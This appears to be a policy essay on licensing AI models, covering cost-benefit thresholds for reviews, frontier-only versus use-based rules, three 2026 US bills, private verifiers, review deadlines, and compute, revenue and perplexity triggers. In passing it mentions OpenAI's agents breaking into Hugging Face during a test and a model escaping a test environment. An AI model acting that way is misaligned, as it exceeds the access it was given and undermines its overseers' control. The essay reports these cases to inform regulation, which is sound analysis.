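Suppose a shop owner fine-tunes a small model to sort customers' emails into complaints, orders and questions. The model saves $500 of work a month. The worst plausible result is that it misfiles urgent complaints for months before anyone notices, costing the shop $20,000 in refunds and lost business. A review takes two months and costs $31,800. All figures except the review cost are assumptions.

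The right-hand side is 2 × $500 + $31,800, or $32,800. The left-hand side can't exceed $20,000, even if the harm is certain and the review is sure to prevent it. The review therefore always costs more than it saves, however good the reviewers are.

The fee is almost all the cost in this example, so a cheaper review could change the result. An automated check that took one day and used a tenth of a staff-day would cost about $176, including the day's delay. It would be worth its cost if p × q were above about 0.9%, for example if the model had a 2% chance of going badly wrong and the check caught half of those cases. But the shop owner would bear nearly all the harm and could run the same check without a law requiring it.

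#### A frontier model

Now suppose that a frontier model adds $500 million a month to what existing models offer, and that a serious harm would cost $200 billion, roughly the damage that Hurricane Katrina did in today's money. A review would take two months, cost $1.6 million and have a 50% chance of preventing the harm. The benefit, delay and harm are again assumptions. The right-hand side is about $1,002 million, and q × H is $100 billion, so the review pays if p is above 1.0%.

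Changing one assumption at a time moves that threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Chance of harm needed for the review to pay |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.0% |
| A delay of two weeks instead of two months | 0.25% |
| A value of $2 billion a month instead of $500 million | 4% |
| A harm of $2 trillion instead of $200 billion | 0.1% |
| A 10% chance of preventing the harm instead of 50% | 5% |

The fee hardly matters here because the delay accounts for more than 99% of the cost. A regulator that spent another $1.6 million on reviewers and finished a month earlier would save society about $500 million. Regulators should therefore staff frontier reviews generously, even if some reviewers are idle between models.

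Whether 1% is realistic is harder to say. If each of 30 frontier models a year had an independent 1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one every year. No AI model has caused one so far, which suggests that the chance was lower for past models, but those models were less capable, so their record is a weak guide to future models. People who think the chance is 0.01% and people who think it is 5% can accept the same formula and reach opposite conclusions about licensing.

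The formula also counts only the cost of delay, although some harmless models would never be approved. If the regulator wrongly refused 1% of harmless frontier models, each worth $6 billion over a year, the expected cost of each review would rise by $60 million and the threshold would rise to about 1.06%. Wrongful refusals therefore add little if they are rare, but at 10% they would add $600 million and raise the threshold to 1.6%.

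### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out deterrence because it counts only the harm that reviewers stop. If developers know that a regulator will test for help with biological weapons, some will remove that ability during training, and the reviewers will find nothing. The review would then look useless even though it had worked. Carpenter and Ting's model implies that this effect could be large for developers who expect a strict review. It would be smaller for a hobbyist who has never heard of the rule.

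A $1.6 million fee is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, while a $31,800 fee would stop most individuals from publishing one. Independent developers accounted for 39% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, according to *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). Their models would disappear or move to places where nobody checks them. Delay also hurts open models more than closed ones, because interest in a new open model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. A two-month review could outlast most of the demand.

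A government could waive fees for small developers and pay for the reviews with taxes. This would help the developers but leave the total cost unchanged, and free applications would probably lengthen the queue.

**Unlicensed foreign models.** A licence binds only developers that the regulator can reach. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to March 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer report, most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. If users could download a similar unlicensed model from abroad, a review at home would prevent less harm, and q would fall. If q fell to the 10% in the table, the chance of harm would have to be 5% for the frontier review to be worth its cost. A ban on unlicensed foreign models might raise q again, but it would be hard to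 enforce because anyone can copy the files.

If approval made hospitals and banks willing to use models they now avoid, it would add value that the formula ignores, as in the example of the $40 product. If a licence brought forward use worth $100 million a month for a year, the $1.2 billion gain would exceed the whole cost of delaying the frontier model. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and it would occur only if buyers trusted the regulator's approvals. It would also be weaker under universal licensing, because a hospital could learn very little about any one model from a mark given to 100,000 models a year after brief automated tests.

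## Which AI models should need a licence

A review can be worth its cost for a frontier model but not for a shop's email sorter, which is a reason to license only some models. A law could select them by capability, by use or by the size of the developer, and comparing costs does not settle which to use. Several critics oppose licensing any model.

### A licence for every model

Hardly anyone defends licensing every AI model. India's permission rule of March 2024 came closest, and the ministry dropped it after two weeks. But the rules for other products offer some serious arguments for the idea. Every new car type sold in Europe needs approval, including the smallest city car, so a carmaker cannot avoid the rule by building a slightly weaker engine. By contrast, an AI rule that starts at 10^26 training operations gives a developer a reason to stop at 9 × 10^25.

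A universal rule also removes the need to predict which models are risky before anyone has tested them, which is difficult because a model's abilities often surprise its developers. Some small models are plainly harmful too, such as one that clones voices for fraud.

According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted model legislation in 2024 that provided for a new federal agency and permits. Its definitions covered general-purpose systems as well as frontier ones, but it still sorted AI systems into risk classes.

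The main objection to licensing every model is the cost, since reviewing 100,000 models a year for 20 days each would take about 9,000 reviewers. Enforcement would also be harder than for cars, because a car factory is hard to hide, but one person can fine-tune a model on a rented chip and publish it under a false name. Someone who intended harm would publish without applying, so the delay would fall on careful developers. US courts might also strike down the rule. Judges have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and they rarely let the government require permission before publication. The law on model weights is unsettled, but requiring a licence from every student who publishes a fine-tune would be harder to defend than requiring one from a few large companies.

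### A licence for frontier models only

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for treating frontier models separately. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Abilities also spread quickly through theft, open release or imitation. All three make a check before release more useful than a punishment afterwards. Sexton's proposal for Third Way, published in August 2026, also focuses on checking the most advanced models before launch.

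The small number of frontier developers also supports this position. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, all of which can afford a review. Capitol Releases collected endorsements of a July bill, and these included the argument that the bill would cover only a handful of companies.

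Critics suspect that licensing would protect the leading AI companies from competition. Several early supporters of licensing, including Altman, worked for them. A high threshold spares start-ups at first, but a start-up reaches it just when it begins to threaten the leaders. By then the fee would hardly matter, but the wait for a licence would, because an established company can sell its previous model in the meantime and a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

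The position also depends on a line between frontier models and the rest, and there are good reasons to doubt that any fixed line will last.

### A licence for risky uses

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, policing, migration, and justice and elections. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts or medical devices can also count as high-risk. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt.

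Licensing AI by its use lets a regulator set concrete requirements. The regulator can ask how often hiring software wrongly rejects qualified women, whereas nobody can say how accurate a general-purpose model should be. This approach also ignores size, so it covers a small credit-scoring model and exempts a large model that writes poems. The EU mostly lets providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, goes further and proposes treating high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer has justified it.

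A list of regulated uses works only if the user belongs to an identifiable organisation that will comply, such as a bank registering its credit-scoring system. A criminal will not declare a plan to attack a hospital's network. Some dangers also arise before there is any use to regulate, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. EU legislators ran into the same problem with the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models. They added such rules during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had appeared.

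### No licence for any model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that a licence cannot keep an ability from people who would misuse it for long, because training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper and much of the knowledge is public. Licensing would also concentrate the market, and if most software relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of it.

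Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) points out that a model often lacks the information to recognise misuse. A phishing email can read like ordinary marketing, with the harm in a link that the sender adds later. The paper therefore recommends strengthening email filters, software security and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls this approach resilience.

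Experience since 2023 supports part of their prediction. Within months, new abilities reach models that anyone can download, but the most advanced models still come from a few companies. A licence could therefore still delay the spread of an ability, which helps if defenders use the time. Resilience suits harms that happen often enough for defenders to learn from them, but it offers less protection against a harm that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

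Neel Guha and colleagues (2024) doubted that governments could run a licensing system. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds technical and institutional obstacles to each. A licensing authority needs an agreed measure of safety, expert staff and a clear definition of what it licenses. Rules can also conflict, since a licence meant to improve safety may reduce competition. The AI Act's missing standards support this argument. But money and time can reduce these obstacles, and the case for trying to license models is stronger for 30 models a year than for 100,000.

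Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to giving officials so much power over a technology they understand less well than its developers do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out his alternative, in which the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and participating developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The suspension of Fable 5 supports his concern about official power, because the government stopped a product without publishing a standard or a reason.

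Under his alternative, a reckless company would not opt in, and the companies that did would lose part of their reason to be careful. The Institute for Security and Technology takes nearly the opposite view on lawsuits, arguing that liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection, is what would make a developer's other duties matter.

### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would stop states from passing new laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

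Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised version would not override stronger state laws and that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as Trahan's summary, and published a discussion draft on 2 December. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced another rival bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none is law.

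| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for larger ones (July text) | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers, including models they use only internally |
| Who tests | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
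| Who can block release | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary |
| When | On evidence of danger; no general approval before release | Before every release | Before internal or external use; most duties start after 18 months |
| Updates | New public report for a "substantially modified" model (July text) | Not covered in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Not covered in Hashim and colleagues' comparison |

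Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing law, because a developer could not release a model until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues say it would make the Trump administration's current practice official. The SAFE AI Act comes close, since models would have to meet government standards and undergo government testing, and the Secretary could stop a release. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version relied on published reports, incident reporting and civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

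Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could also make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, rate the Act the best of the three because of these powers, but they object to the 18-month delay, during which a frontier developer may release several generations of models. The Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, so for the first 18 months the law would work more like the recall of Fable 5 than like type approval.

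None of the sponsors presents the bill as universal licensing. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Companies are lobbying over the details. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop a dangerous release.

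### Private verifiers or government testers

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. Large developers would also need an auditor to certify that they complied with their own framework, as Policy Gradients explains. The assessment therefore concerns the company's procedures more than any single model, much as audits under UN Regulation 156 examine how a carmaker manages software updates.

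Under an earlier draft, verifiers would also have monitored risk continuously and reported to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block its release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The article argues for private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet, so funding CAISI to run them would not be enough. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes IVOs, expects competition between verifiers to produce better tests than fixed rules would.

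Competition may also reward leniency, as it did among New York's garages. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse, because a verifier that worked for all five at equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The threat of losing a government licence would discourage leniency, but only if the government could detect it. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are so few developers.

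Government testing needs staff, and CAISI's current budget pays for about 29 reviewers. That is fewer than six for each of five companies, and some of the reviewers have other work. The institute warns that a rule requiring tests is binding only to the extent that CAISI can run them. The FRONTIER Act would have the same problem because someone has to license and supervise the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticised the July text for doing so little to establish the office responsible.

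In September, Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require every developer to accept them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Anthropic and OpenAI already host some outside assessors but can end or narrow those arrangements.

### What happens if the reviewer misses a deadline

A licensing law can set a deadline and let the developer release the model if the reviewer has not decided by then. This protects companies from indefinite delay. Under the American drug law of 1938, for example, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

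The thalidomide case shows how that default affected reviewers. The American company Merrell applied to sell the drug in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, was not satisfied with the evidence, and whenever the deadline approached she told the company its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. A less persistent or busier reviewer might have let the deadline pass. Merrell eventually withdrew the application, and Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962.

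American law on new industrial chemicals changed in the same direction in 2016. Before then, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency unless the agency acted. Congress then required the agency to decide on every new chemical before a company could make it. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days. The agency had too few reviewers, so the new requirement created a backlog.

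A government that wants no licensing could use automatic approval to avoid it by leaving the agency short of staff. If unanswered applications were refused instead, a government could block a company it dislikes by never answering its application.

The frontier example from the cost calculation gives a rough way to set the deadline. That model was worth $500 million a month, and the harm would cost $200 billion. If the chance of harm is 1%, the expected harm is $2 billion, so an extra month of review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of preventing the harm by at least 25 percentage points. At a 5% chance of harm, five points would be enough. At 0.1%, no extra month is justified, because the expected harm is $200 million, less than the cost of a month's delay. The estimated chance of harm should be based on what the reviewers have found by then. If they have found no warning signs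 after two months, a third month is hard to justify.

The default when a review deadline passes could also depend on whether the developer can undo the release. A hosted model could go on sale while the review continues, because its developer can still switch it off. Nobody can recall open weights, so they should stay unpublished, perhaps with a right to demand a decision from a court. Hashim and colleagues mention no review deadline in any of the three bills. The voluntary framework under Trump's executive order limits the wait before a model can go to trusted partners to 30 days, which works much like automatic release.

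### Compute and revenue thresholds

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26. California includes the operations used for later training, and a state department must advise every year on whether to change the law's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, argues that how California applies the law will affect rules elsewhere.

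Training compute has advantages as a trigger for licensing. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator can check the estimate against chip purchases and electricity bills. Compute is also much harder to fake than a test score.

But the link between compute and ability has weakened. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American models on many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated that it took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI also concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5. Developers can reduce the compute further by distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one.

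*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 after about 27 months. The cost of running models has fallen even faster, by about 13-fold a year for a given benchmark score, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, a 750-fold drop. An ability therefore soon becomes affordable for people with little money.

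Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that no longer stand out and misses efficient ones that do. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass fixed thresholds, and also tried a moving one. They estimate that a law covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. At 1,000 staff-days each, reviewing 15 models a year would take about 68 reviewers.

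A threshold that rises as developers train bigger models keeps the licensing workload steady, but it also exempts models that are no safer than when they would have needed a licence. Exempting a model makes sense if others with the same ability are already on sale. It makes less sense if those models are hosted behind safeguards and the new one has open weights.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. Licensing only frontier models would therefore delay wide access to a dangerous ability by months, unless the rule also covered the open-weight models that catch up.

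A revenue test is simpler because accountants already check revenue, and it spares universities and small firms. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act applied to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and California and New York use the same figure for their heaviest duties. But revenue measures a developer's ability to pay rather than the danger of its models. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 to build AI more capable than people, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product, so it would have fallen below the threshold.

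Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a better version in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which would cover companies that spend more than some large amount, such as $1 billion a year, on AI research and development. It would include companies without sales. Because the duty would apply to the company, a small update or an internal model could not escape it by using little compute. A very efficient developer could still stay below the spending threshold, as DeepSeek might have.

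### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The measure they suggested, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They did not propose licensing, but a law could use perplexity to decide which models need a licence.

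To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability the model assigned to each actual next word. Suppose these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the perplexity is 2^2, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

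The measure is attractive to a regulator because a computer can calculate it in hours, it changes smoothly, and it reflects better data and methods, which compute does not. Regulators can also compare models with people. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts and estimated that each letter carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

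Kaplan's objection is strong. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model as an agent without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company near the limit could therefore stop training on text early and spend more on reinforcement learning. Perplexity also does not measure the abilities a model gains from access to tools. Companies divide text into units differently, so testers would have to convert the results to a common unit. They would also need text that no developer had used in training.

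Perplexity could still serve as one trigger among several. A law might require a licence if a model crossed a threshold for compute, for perplexity or for a set of automated tests of hacking and other dangerous skills, and let the regulator add a model that crossed none of them. A developer trying to avoid a licence would then have to evade every threshold at once. This would produce more false alarms, but they matter little among a few dozen models from companies that already run such tests. No single number is a reliable criterion, but a combination that the regulator revises each year probably would be, at least for deciding which developers to examine.

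### What a frontier-only rule would miss

Some specialised models are dangerous even though they take far less computation to train than frontier models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At roughly six operations per weight for each letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations (6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion), which is below every general threshold in force. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, but the law did not require them to. Biden's executive order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a licensing law could do the same.

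A rule that applies at release also doesn't cover companies' internal use of a model before then. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that would have models tested before companies use them internally. The July FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

Licensing rules are harder to write for modified models. A draft statute by Dean Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result, while the EU's one-third rule usually excludes small modifiers. If Congress combined a definition like Ball's with a licence based only on capability, a hospital that fine-tuned an open frontier model to write discharge letters could become responsible for a frontier model. A revenue or spending test for AI companies would exempt the hospital, but it would also exempt a small group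 that deliberately removed the same model's safeguards. This gap strengthens the case for testing open models before release in their most dangerous fine-tuned form.

Models below the frontier can also cause ordinary harms. A hiring tool can be biased, a chatbot can give bad medical advice, and a small image model can make sexual pictures of real people. A licence for frontier models does not address these harms. Product liability, criminal law and rules on use can address at least the first two.

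### Lighter duties below the line

Registration is the cheapest way to cover more models. A developer would file its name, the model's origin and training compute, and an emergency contact, without waiting for permission. At ten minutes per filing, 100,000 filings a year would take about ten full-time staff, compared with 9,000 for full reviews. A register would help a regulator quickly find out who had built on a model with a newly discovered flaw, but it would not make a model safe. Anonymous developers would ignore it, though a platform such as Hugging Face could refuse unregistered uploads above a certain size. The July FRONTIER Act proposed a public register, but only of large frontier developers.

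Incident reporting suits frequent, smaller harms, which a frontier licence does not cover. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced developers. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The July FRONTIER Act also had a 72-hour limit and, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, required some incidents to be reported even if they caused no harm. Such reports are useful because a model that escapes a test environment without doing damage is a warning that another might do some.

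Extending such reports to small developers would be harder. A company that runs its own chatbot can see what went wrong, but the developer of an open model may never hear about a failure on someone else's computer. The business using the model would have to report it instead, and may not know which model is inside the software it bought. Reports could still help the regulator decide where to set the licensing threshold. Several serious incidents involving models just below it would be evidence for lowering it, and a run of reviews that found nothing would be a reason to raise it.
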